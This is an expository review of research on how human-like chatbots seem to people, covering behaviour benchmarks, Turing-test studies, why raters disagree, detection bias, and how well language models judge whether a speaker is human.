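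*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with the human supporters in an existing set of emotional-support conversations. All eight, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored higher than the humans on empathy and validation. In one human conversation, the supporter reassured a student who was anxious about a test, then asked, "What was your score?" GPT-4.1, by contrast, kept offering comfort after its simulated user had gone back to talking about a budget. People validate each other less often than chatbots do, so a higher AnthroBench count on these behaviours means a model is less like a real person.

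### When the behaviours first appear

Ibrahim and colleagues recorded the turn in which each behaviour first appeared in a conversation. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of these first appearances came in turns two to five, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed them.

This is a good reason to test whole conversations, but it doesn't show that longer conversations draw the behaviour out. Suppose a chatbot has the same chance p of showing a behaviour in every reply. The share of first appearances that come after turn one is then

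1 − p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

For a behaviour that occurs in 10% of replies, this is 76%. It stays above half for any behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 48% of replies, which includes most of those on the list. A chatbot that was equally likely to show a given behaviour in every turn would therefore produce much the same result. If anything needs explaining, it is why five behaviours mostly appeared immediately. The likely reason is that the opening questions aimed to provoke them.

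A second finding is closer to evidence that human-like behaviour builds up during a conversation. A reply was more likely to contain a human-like behaviour if the previous one did, particularly for claims about feelings and bodies. This could be because a chatbot's earlier text, such as an invented childhood memory, makes similar text more probable. But the simulated user had instructions to keep to the opening question, so a conversation that began with childhood would keep inviting such claims anyway.

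Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested build-up more directly in *CoMPASS*. They object that AnthroBench's conversations last only five turns and that its simulated user never pushes for intimacy. Their own conversations last up to 12 turns, and the simulated user increasingly treats the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people. In matched control conversations, the same user does none of this. According to their main model judge, all eight chatbots more readily accepted being treated as having human qualities when the user escalated. AnthroBench's counts best describe ordinary friendly conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues themselves warn against treating them as an upper limit.

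### Do the counts match what people perceive?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the 14 behaviours affect how human a chatbot seems by having 1,101 people talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers instructed one version to show all the behaviours and to claim sentience and a body, and the other to show none of them. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

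Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on four five-point scales, such as machine-like to human-like. The average was 4.00 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

The other measure was indirect. Participants wrote a short paragraph describing the chatbot, and a program estimated how readily words like "he" or "she" would fit in place of its name. In the typical description, a human framing was four times as likely as a non-human one in the first group, and three times as likely in the second. This evidence is much weaker than the ratings. The same calculation gives 52% here, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The paper reports p < 0.05, but the usual formula gives about 0.17 for groups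 of this size, so the result holds only if some participants dropped out of this comparison or many scores were tied.

The ratings show that the behaviours, taken together, make a chatbot seem more human. They don't show which of the 14 matter, because the two versions differed on all of them at once. They also don't show whether people would notice the small differences between ordinary chatbots. People still saw something human in the version with the behaviours removed, which was instructed to deny having any feelings: it averaged 3.23 on the scale from unconscious to conscious, slightly above the midpoint.

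### Replies A and B under both measures

The table applies both measures to the two invented replies about the cancelled flight. The entries are predictions based on the measures' definitions, not output from GPT-2 or a model judge.

| Measure | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| HumT | Raised by the apology, lowered by the list | Raised by short, conversational wording |
| First-person pronouns | Yes: "I'm", "me" | No |
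| Empathy | Yes | Probably |
| Validation | Yes: "That must be incredibly frustrating" | Probably: "thats the worst" |
| Emotions | Possibly: "so sorry" | Possibly: "ugh" |
| Relatability | No | Possibly |
| Other nine behaviours | No | No |

Both replies should have a more human-like tone than plain travel advice, but it is hard to guess which would get the higher HumT. On AnthroBench, reply A would probably score at least as high as reply B, because it has the pronouns and the more explicit sympathy. HAL's formula, by contrast, gave reply A a 3% probability of being human and reply B 94%.

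The disagreement arises because neither HumT nor AnthroBench penalises the habits that show a chatbot wrote reply A. AnthroBench has no entry for a numbered list, and HumT's 300-character limit cuts the reply off just as the closing offer of help begins. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do score such habits in *AnthroDial*, with rubrics for how much information a message contains, how the speaker paces the messages and how the conversation develops. They want a chatbot that behaves like a real person, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues want to find behaviour that leads people to treat a chatbot like a real person.

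A text can have a human-like tone even when it makes clear that a machine wrote it. Cheng and colleagues give "You can call me Claude" as an example of a chatbot output with a positive HumT. In their sample of the annotation task, "Hello! How can I assist you today?" is labelled "human-like", although it is a very typical chatbot greeting.

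## Why raters disagree

Two careful raters can give opposite ratings to a greeting like "Hello! How can I assist you today?" One notices that it is polite and says "I", as a person would, while the other recognizes it as a common chatbot greeting. They disagree because raters who are asked whether something sounds human aren't told which human to imagine or what to compare it with.

### Different ideas of a human

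In the cancelled-flight example, the apology and numbered list make Reply A a poor imitation of a friend but a fairly good one of an airline's customer-service agent. A rater who imagines a friend might give it a 1 out of 5, while one who imagines an agent might give it a 4. Reply B would get the opposite ratings, since few airline agents write "ugh, thats the worst".

A chatbot's designers can choose a character that makes the test easier to pass. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reports that the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a 2014 event that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges who think they are talking to a child writing in a second language will probably excuse odd grammar and gaps in knowledge that would seem suspicious in an adult native speaker.

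The persona in Jones and Bergen's games may have worked similarly. The persona's instructions were to keep most replies under five words and not to pretend to know much about the world. Interrogators could easily accept this from a shy 19-year-old, but it would look evasive coming from a retired history teacher.

The standard also changes with the setting. HAL's formula, for example, would classify most real people talking to a doctor as machines, because Hasan and colleagues fitted it to casual games. A human rater used to text messages could make the same mistake.

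### Opposite readings of the same cue

Raters who notice the same cue can draw opposite conclusions from it. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators mistook ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for the human and explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Another made the same mistake, with 87% confidence, because the real person seemed too unpleasant: "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

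Many of the players who judged ELIZA to be human said it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, so some of its wins came from players' reasoning about what AI is like rather than from careless guessing.

Other interrogators couldn't name a cue. One preferred GPT-4.5 to a person because it "had human vibes", while the person "had human imitation vibes". When two people report a gut feeling, a researcher can't tell from their answers whether they reacted to the same thing.

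Confidence isn't a reliable guide to who judged well. One interrogator who wrote about vibes was 87% confident but wrong. Undergraduates who thought they had done well generally had, but Jones and Bergen found no such link among the Prolific players.

### Nothing to compare with

Raters who see only one witness have to rely on a general idea of how people talk, and these ideas differ, whereas an interrogator in a three-party test can compare two witnesses directly. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes this objection to an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted with a single partner and guessed whether it was a person or an AI. The game's instructions were also unclear, so some human players answered as they thought an AI would, and mistaking these players for machines reveals little about a rater's judgement.

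With no comparison available, a verdict depends heavily on how common the rater thinks bots are. Suppose a message is twice as typical of people as of chatbots. The odds that a person wrote it are then

odds of a human = odds beforehand × 2

Two raters can interpret a message identically and still disagree because they expect different proportions of bots. Suppose both think a human is twice as likely as a bot to write the message. A rater who expects equal numbers of people and bots starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the writer is human and ends with 2 to 1, a 67% probability, so this rater answers "human". A rater who thinks four out of five accounts are bots starts with 1 to 4 and ends with 2 to 4, or 33%, and answers "machine".

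Judges' overall leanings differ between studies. Judges leaned towards "AI" in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, while Zhang and colleagues' readers leaned towards "human". Jones and Bergen suggest that their judges may have assumed few humans were online, or strongly disliked the idea of being deceived.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of expectations by telling some judges that humans had produced half of the responses. This made no significant difference. But many judges would assume an even split anyway, so the information may not have changed anyone's expectations. A stronger test would be to tell one group that 10% of the responses were human and another that 90% were.

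Expectations also change over time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* argues that humans are easy to identify when AI systems are poor, and that judges should mistake more people for machines as they come to think of AI as capable. If so, an unchanged chatbot could get different results in 2023 and 2026.

### Do experienced judges do better?

Three studies compared judges with more and less experience of AI, and their results seem to conflict:

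| Study | What people judged | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Recorded speech | Self-reported familiarity with AI | 78.8% correct in the most familiar group, 64.2% in the least |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written responses in three language tasks | 33 AI experts compared with other judges | Experts better at recognising AI responses, no significant difference for human ones |
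| Jones and Bergen | Live text chats | Self-reported knowledge of language models and use of chatbots | No consistent effect |

Experience with AI may help raters spot a machine only when it has recognisable habits. The voice systems that Li and colleagues tested had a rigid rhythm, used few fillers such as "um", and agreed too enthusiastically. A frequent user of voice assistants would have heard these habits before. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, by contrast, removed many of the habits that a regular chatbot user would look for.

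If this is right, experience should have helped more against the machines without a persona. Jones and Bergen have published their data, so others could check this.

Experienced judges may also just be more suspicious, which would be a difference in bias, not sensitivity. In the speech study's test set, 288 of the 430 dialogues had a synthetic voice. If listeners heard the same mix, someone who always answered "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether the familiar group was better at telling human and synthetic voices apart or just more inclined to answer "machine".

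The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study identified more machines without doing significantly worse at identifying humans, which suggests real skill. But with only 33 experts, the study could have missed a modest increase in the number of humans mistaken for machines.

Jones and Bergen could also have missed a moderate effect. Each interrogator gave only four verdicts, so individual accuracy was a noisy measure. If they had split either group of players into more and less experienced halves, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would have been about eight or nine points. The speech study found a gap of 14.6 points between the most and least familiar groups, but a gap between halves would be smaller.

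Age also complicates the comparison. Younger listeners did better in the speech study. Li and colleagues attribute this to greater exposure to AI, but sharper hearing or more practice with online games could also have helped. Gender and education made little difference.

A little practice doesn't seem to make judges experts. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, then tested them without feedback. These judges improved slightly, but not significantly. The most useful next experiment would be to give the same judges both speech and persona-prompted text, and calculate their sensitivity and bias separately.

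### Ratings in ten countries

People who know they are talking to a chatbot also disagree about how human it seems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a first study in which 1,100 people in ten countries each chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. The researchers told everyone that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pretend to be human.

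Even so, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and only 25% called it machine-like. Average ratings on the five-point scale fell into two clusters:

| Countries | Participants | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil | 600 | 3.98 | 1.19 |
| United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 500 | 3.29 | 1.25 |

The researchers formed the clusters after seeing the averages, which exaggerates the gap. But with at least 100 people per country, grouping ten countries this way would produce a gap of only about 0.2 if their true averages were identical, so most of the 0.69 gap is probably real.

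It is less clear why ratings differed between countries. People in some countries may be more willing to see human qualities in a machine, or may use the top of a rating scale more often. GPT-4o may also write more naturally in some languages than in others. Ratings were somewhat higher in countries that are culturally more distant from the United States, but the correlation wasn't significant, and ten countries are too few to establish a pattern.

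Most of the disagreement was between people in the same cluster. Based on the figures in the table, the difference between clusters accounts for only about 7% of the variation in individual ratings, so where a rater lives is a poor predictor of their rating. A randomly chosen person from the first cluster would rate higher than one from the second about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

Age had some effect, with ratings rising until around 50 and then falling. Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI. Experience with AI may help people recognize one when they haven't been told what they're talking to, without changing how human it seems when they know it's an AI.

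Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, and used a language model to sort the answers:

| Aspect | Share of participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% |
| Response speed | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | Under 0.5% |

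Even the most common aspect came up in less than a third of the answers, so two participants who gave the chatbot a 4 could easily have had different reasons. Participants' answers also depend on what they are asked. Hardly anyone mentioned consciousness unprompted, yet 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked about it. Some may have already believed this without thinking to mention it, while others may have formed an opinion only because the questionnaire asked for one. The ratings don't show which happened, so a high score for consciousness is weak evidence that the idea influenced how people saw the chatbot.

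### People taken for machines

Raters disagree about people as well as machines because they don't recognise people reliably. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, readers who saw a conversation between two humans called the speakers human only 64% of the time.

Hearing real voices helps raters recognize humans, but they still make mistakes. In a study by Li and colleagues, listeners judged recordings of two people talking to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had removed many recordings in which speakers interrupted each other, because most of the machines couldn't interrupt. This made the comparison fairer but removed a cue that would have helped listeners recognize the human speakers.

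Raters find prose even harder to classify. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters could call a text human, AI or a mixture. They correctly identified only five of the 30 texts written entirely by people, calling 12 mixed and 13 AI. The sample was small, and raters who were unsure were probably tempted to choose "mixture".

These mistakes may not affect everyone equally. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed raters press releases with the name and photo of an invented freelancer. Humans had written all the releases, but the researchers reworded parts of half of them to sound more like AI. Raters thought AI had written the release in 42.0% of cases when the freelancer seemed East Asian and in 35.1% when the freelancer seemed to be a white American.

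This difference was statistically significant in a simple analysis but not in a larger one that included writing style. Style can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same mix of styles by design. The larger analysis probably measured the difference within only one style, using half the data. The evidence for a small bias is therefore weak but still worth taking seriously.

In separate experiments, raters suspected men of using AI more often than they suspected women (42.2% versus 35.3%), and Kadoma and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white freelancers. All these results are based on names and faces, so they show what raters assume about people, not whether second-language writing itself looks machine-made.

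Research on second-language and autistic writing has mostly tested detection programs. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English writers. Turnitin, which sells such a detector, found a significant difference only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, but nearly all chat messages are that short.

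Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five false alarms per thousand posts. After they allowed for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 1.5 times as high for the autism forums.

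The researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic, and they tested only one old detector. They also couldn't explain the difference. A common theory is that detectors flag predictable wording and sentences of similar length, but the two sets of posts were about the same on both measures.

Chambers and Kelley offer only anecdotes about human judges, such as a professor who was accused of using AI to write their emails and thought it was because they were autistic. It is plausible that judges would mistake autistic people for chatbots, because diagnostic guides describe autistic language as "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", and people look for similar traits in chatbots. A good test would ask judges to assess live chats with autistic and non-autistic people, and with native and second-language speakers, without telling them who belonged to which group.

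A false accusation of using AI can hurt a freelancer's chances of being hired. Kadoma and colleagues' raters put their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at about 75 out of 100 when they didn't suspect AI and about 40 when they strongly suspected it. Suspicion may not explain the whole drop, because a rater who finds a text poor may suspect AI for that reason.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers who want to know how much raters disagree often report the percentage of cases on which they agree. This can be misleading because two people will agree on some cases even if they answer at random. *Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this. The best-known version for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

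κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 dialogues "human" or "machine" and agree on 70. If each calls half of them human, they would both say "human" by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say "machine" in another 25%. Chance agreement is 50%, so

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

The raters achieved 40% of the possible improvement on chance. Kappa is negative if they agree less often than chance would predict.

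Two raters can agree on 70% of dialogues and still do little better than chance. If each rater calls 80 out of 100 dialogues human, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06.

AnthroBench provides real examples. Ibrahim and colleagues had three people check each of 924 chatbot replies for human-like behaviours, and reported Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two raters. The chance figures below follow from the other two columns:

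| Behaviour | Agreement | Chance agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87.5% | 67% | 0.62 |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 50% | 0.11 |
| Calling the relationship a friendship or romance | 95.6% | 95% | 0.10 |

The raters could have achieved nearly all of their high agreement on friendship and romance by answering "no" almost every time. On the few replies where someone said "yes", the others often disagreed. When a behaviour is this rare, a handful of replies can also change alpha a lot. Personal history had the highest alpha of the 13 behaviours they rated. Raters can check fairly easily whether a chatbot claims to have had a childhood, whereas their ratings of empathy depend on what each of them thinks empathy is.

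Kappa and alpha measure whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Two raters who both believe that machines never make typos will agree with each other and make the same mistakes.

### What better methods can fix

An anchored scale describes what each number means, as in a rubric that gives a 3 to replies that sound like a textbook. This helps when raters have similar impressions but use the numbers differently. The instructions can also specify what kind of human raters should imagine, such as a friend texting back or an airline agent on a busy day.

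Instructions can tell raters which human to compare the AI with, but someone still has to choose that human, and a score based on a friend won't apply to an agent. Instructions also don't remove every difference in interpretation. Ibrahim and colleagues' raters had written guidance and a worked example, yet their agreement on empathy was barely above chance.

In a paired comparison, raters choose the more human of two conversations. Because they have to pick one, how strictly they rate and how common they think bots are don't matter. But the result depends on the other conversation in the pair, and raters may still disagree about which kind of person to imagine.

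Adding raters reduces the effect of individual quirks on the average. With a standard deviation of 1.2, typical of the ten-country study, the standard error of the average is 1.2 / √9 = 0.4 for nine ratings and 0.2 for 36. But an average can hide a real division among raters. If half of them give a reply 1 and half give it 5, its average is 3, the same as for a reply that everyone rates 3. Researchers should therefore publish how many people gave each rating, along with the average.

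Adding raters can make a majority verdict less accurate if most of them share a mistaken belief. If nine raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 90% of the time. But interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time, so the majority verdict of nine such interrogators, also judging independently, would be right about 7% of the time.

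## Language models as raters

Recruiting people to judge conversations is slow and expensive, while a model can rate thousands of them overnight. Whether it can replace people depends on the purpose. An accurate model is enough for identifying which accounts are bots, but a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot will fool people needs a model that makes the same mistakes they do.

Most published results are about accuracy, and they seem to conflict. In one study, model judges recognised 3% of the machines they judged, and in another, a judge built on a language model classified 96% of recordings correctly. The judges in these two studies had quite different tasks.

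### Asking for a direct verdict

Hasan and colleagues showed six models the 557 pairs of conversations behind HAL and asked which witness in each pair was human. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 65%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. Random guessing would almost never score as low as 39% on 557 pairs, so the weakest model was systematically choosing the machine.

Newer models do better on the same pairs. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, report 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5, but almost all of their success came from machines without a persona:

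| Judge | No persona (286 pairs) | Persona (271 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% | 75.9% |
| Original interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% | 54.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the better detector in both columns, but a developer who used it to predict people's verdicts would underestimate how often the machine with a persona passes as human. It picked that machine as the human in 41% of pairs, whereas people did so in 60%.

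These scores may also be somewhat inflated. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges were released after the witnesses, so the judges' training data may have included text by those witnesses.

*When machines judge humanness*, a Paris study published in a journal in October 2026, reported a much worse result. Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions, then gave a verdict and a probability that the partner was human. They recognised only three AI partners.

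News reports differ on how many tests that was out of. Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, gives 238, while Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, gives 98. The study had 238 tests in total, and the human partners were 20 members of the research group. If each of the seven judges questioned all 20, then 140 tests were with humans and 98 were with AI partners, and three out of 98 is 3%.

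On average, the judges put the probability of being human at 88% for the AI partners and 78% for the real humans. A general bias towards "human" would explain why they identified so few machines, but not why they rated the machines as more likely to be human than the people.

The judges' questions may have contributed, since they were most often about feelings (14%) and memories (13%), which language models can easily invent. The judges most often based their verdicts on how authentic the partner's personality or emotions seemed. The human partners knew that an AI was examining them and may have answered more stiffly than they would to a friend.

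The task also differed from the one in *Inverse Turing Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 had two transcripts and knew that exactly one witness was human. The seven chatbots met one partner at a time and could call everyone human. They were also older models, and even with pairs to compare, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 58% to 60%.

Model judges also do badly in group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents held timed group discussions and then tried to identify the humans. AI judges from every model family tested did worse than the people, although their instructions presented the task as a Turing test. The AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', so a judge could have done well using message length alone.

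### Asking for ratings and letting a formula decide

All six of Hasan and colleagues' models were more useful when they rated HAL's 32 traits and a fitted formula made the decision:

| Model | Direct verdict on a pair | Trait ratings and formula, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.4% | 73.9% |
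| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.7% | 70.6% |

GPT-OSS 120B went from well below chance to 74%, so its ratings must have contained information that separated humans from machines, even though its own verdicts were usually wrong. A model can correctly identify a witness's lowercase writing and typos and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because judging one conversation is harder than choosing between two. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for Turing tests, an unbiased judge that is right about 77.5% of single conversations should be right about

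Φ(√2 × z(0.775)) ≈ 86%

of pairs. The formula's advantage over GPT-5's direct verdicts is therefore larger than the 13 points in the table.

But Hasan and colleagues fitted the formula to conversations whose speakers were labelled as human or machine, while the models that gave direct verdicts had no labelled examples. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the labelled transcripts without any trait ratings, and it reached 78%. Much of HAL's gain may therefore come from learning how these particular machines write.

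### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Zhang and colleagues used an even simpler judge, a support vector machine, which is a standard program for finding the boundary that best separates two classes. A language model first turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled responses and tested it by tenfold cross-validation, as with HAL.

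| Task and judge | Humans recognised | Machines recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions, people | 67% | 46% | 56.5% |
| Picture captions, classifier | 72% | 83% | 77.5% |
| Conversation, people | 66% | 47% | 56.5% |
| Conversation, classifier | 65% | 67% | 66% |

In the conversation task, the classifier saw only one sentence, whereas people read the whole exchange. Its sensitivity was still more than twice theirs (d′ of 0.83 versus 0.34). It also did much better than people in a third task, where humans and machines had named the first word that a cue word brought to mind.

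BlenderBot was the hardest machine for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to the conversation as a whole and miss statistical patterns in single sentences.

The classifier's lead over people in conversation depended on its training. With only as many labelled examples as people had received in a feedback experiment, it did about as well as those people. On machines missing from its training data, it did slightly worse than people. It still did better than people on unfamiliar machines in the other two tasks, but a developer with a new chatbot can't assume that a classifier trained on other chatbots will work.

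Hager and colleagues' best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the probability a language model assigns to each word. It judged 89% of pairs correctly when it read only the witnesses' messages, and persona prompts made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, because it detects the style of modern language models and ELIZA isn't one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both recognised ELIZA every time.

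### Listening instead of reading

In their speech study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues tested people and models as judges of the same recordings. They invited 28 speakers from ten countries and regions to a studio to talk with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The dialogues were in English or Chinese, covered ten everyday topics and mostly lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

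Many systems tended to say that they were assistants, so the speakers tried to steer them away from doing so. Some speakers opened with an opinion, such as being puzzled by people who shower in the morning. Others gave the system a role, such as a mother discussing her child's exam grade. The researchers then discarded dialogues in which the system still revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses and volume in the rest.

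The finished collection had 669 of these dialogues, 673 between two humans, and 144 in which synthetic voices read a script. In an online game, 397 people listened to them and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. They judged the voice systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 70% or more for real people.

Evening out the pauses and removing the dialogues in which a system gave itself away should have made the machines harder to spot, so their low scores are more convincing.

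People's ratings of the dialogues on 18 traits show what had gone wrong. The traits fall into five categories:

| Category | What the ratings showed about the voice systems |
|---|---|
| Meaning and use of language | Close to human on logic and memory, but few vague words such as "probably" |
| Rhythm, intonation and stress | Too regular, with weak or misplaced emphasis |
| Sounds of the body, such as breathing | Mostly missing |
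| Emotional expression | Weak in the wording and weaker in the voice |
| Mechanical persona | Too much agreement, apology and thanks, in formal language |

As an example of the last problem, the system calls someone's five-day trip around Korea "absolutely amazing" and a "fantastic choice". Listeners judged the scripted synthetic voices to be human more often than most of the nine systems, but less often than real people. Li and colleagues conclude that sound quality alone can't explain the systems' failures, since the scripted voices had similar acoustic flaws.

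### Why nine model judges failed at speech

Li and colleagues next asked nine models that accept audio to classify the 430 test dialogues. The table shows results for three of these models, for people, and for a judge that the researchers trained themselves. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Humans recognised | Machines recognised | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
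| Li and colleagues' trained judge | 95% | 95% | 96% | 3.3 |
| People | 70% | 74% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 65% | 63% | 0.6 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 79% | 57% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 14% | 41% | 0.7 |

The nine models averaged 45% accuracy, and Gemini scored highest. None beat the 67% that a judge would get by always answering "machine" without listening.

GPT-4o Audio's d′ is about the same as Gemini's, although its score of 41% is much lower. It called nearly every speaker human, but did so somewhat more often when the speaker was human. With a different threshold, it might have judged about as well as Gemini. A different threshold wouldn't help most of the other models, whose d′ values were close to zero or negative.

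The trained judge, which bases its verdict on predictions of the 18 ratings, started from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that scored 42% unaided. When Li and colleagues trained the same model to give the verdict directly, accuracy rose only to 57%. (The results for each kind of dialogue imply slightly lower totals than the published ones, about 95% and 55%.)

This is stronger evidence for rating traits first than HAL's table, because both versions learned from labelled dialogues. But it is only one comparison, and poorly chosen training settings may have hurt the direct version's results.

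The judge might also have learned to recognise the recording conditions rather than the speakers, because many of the human dialogues came from existing collections, while the machine ones came from a single studio. Li and colleagues partly address this by testing the judge on 192 dialogues from three other sources, including noisy telephone calls between people and clean recordings of native speakers. It got 97% right. However, none of those sources contained a new voice system talking with a person, which is what a developer would want the judge to assess.

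### Voice and video systems in late 2026

The nine systems date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one newer system has been much better at convincing people that it is human. On 1 October 2026 Tavus, a video-agent company, announced Griffin, which listens, watches and talks at the same time. After a one-minute video call with Griffin, 48% of people who hadn't been told what it was thought they had been talking to a real person. 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 26 of 54 people, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system.

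That is a large improvement, although with so few calls the 95% interval is about 35% to 61%. The result doesn't directly overturn Li and colleagues' finding, because their listeners knew that some speakers were machines and were trying to spot them, while Tavus's callers had less reason to be suspicious. The reported result also has no figure for human callers. Griffin's 48% would be a clear failure if people believed 95% of real humans under the same conditions, but close to a pass if they believed only 55%.

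NVIDIA's *VideoFDB*, a benchmark for video conversation, found no agent close to the human level. On a five-point scale for conversational flow, humans scored 4.20, the best agent 3.54, and the closed-source agents 2.20 to 2.81. Some of the largest gaps were in handling pauses and in silent signals such as nodding. Tavus advertises both abilities in Griffin, which it says nods along and gives people room to think. Griffin has probably overtaken the 2025 systems in short calls with unsuspecting people, but showing that it can pass would require a test with suspicious judges and human callers.

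### How model judges go wrong

A model judge may favour writing like its own. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts of Turing tests and called the best GPT-4 witness human more often than they did real people. People who read the transcripts made the same mistake, so the result may be due to GPT-4 being convincing rather than to favouritism.

A proper test would check whether each model rates its own family higher than other judges rate that family. The Paris study had nearly the right design, since its total of 98 tests is consistent with seven judges each testing seven chatbots under two prompts. But each judge would then have had only two conversations with each chatbot, and the study recorded only three detections in total, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

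A judge can also find it easier to detect a witness that uses the same model. One of Zhang and colleagues' classifiers used numbers from Word2Vec, an older language program, and recognised Word2Vec's own word associations almost perfectly. Either effect would distort a comparison between chatbots, so it is safer to use judges from several model families.

A bias towards answering "human" matters as much in a model judge as in a person. With GPT-4o Audio as the judge, 86% of the synthetic speakers in the speech study would have passed. Paired comparisons remove this bias, but a model judge may then favour whichever conversation comes first. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal this preference.

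The prompt can change the result too. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, ChatGPT judged poorly when it received only the conversation. With one labelled example in the prompt, it recognised 59% of humans and 56% of machines, slightly better overall than people. Even then, it was close to guessing when both speakers were human or both were machines, but it beat the trained classifier when one was human and the other a machine.

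Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably help. On Hager and colleagues' pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63% with no reasoning and 58% with maximum reasoning, a drop that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% in both settings.

### Calibrating a model judge against people

Calibration means comparing the judge with human labels before relying on it, and correcting it where possible. These labels can be records of who actually wrote each conversation, which show whether the judge is right, or verdicts or ratings from several people, which show whether it predicts human reactions. A developer trying to predict whether users will be fooled needs the second kind. GPTZero, with 89% accuracy, would be a poor choice for this because the interrogators were right only 55% of the time.

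The conversations should come from the setting where the judge will work, for the same reason that HAL needed a new threshold for medical talk. They should include plenty of real people. If a judge recognises about 70% of them, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

human conversations. The machine side should include systems with and without personas, and at least one that played no part in choosing the prompt, weights or threshold.

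People and models should judge the same material under the same conditions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) is a good example. In it, 1,904 people and GPT-4 judged answers by humans and GPT-4, and 1,920 other people and GPT-5 judged answers by humans and GPT-5. Each person gave only one verdict, so nobody could learn patterns in the machine's answers from earlier trials. The models ran with some randomness in their output, which is a reason to repeat each model verdict and report how often it changes.

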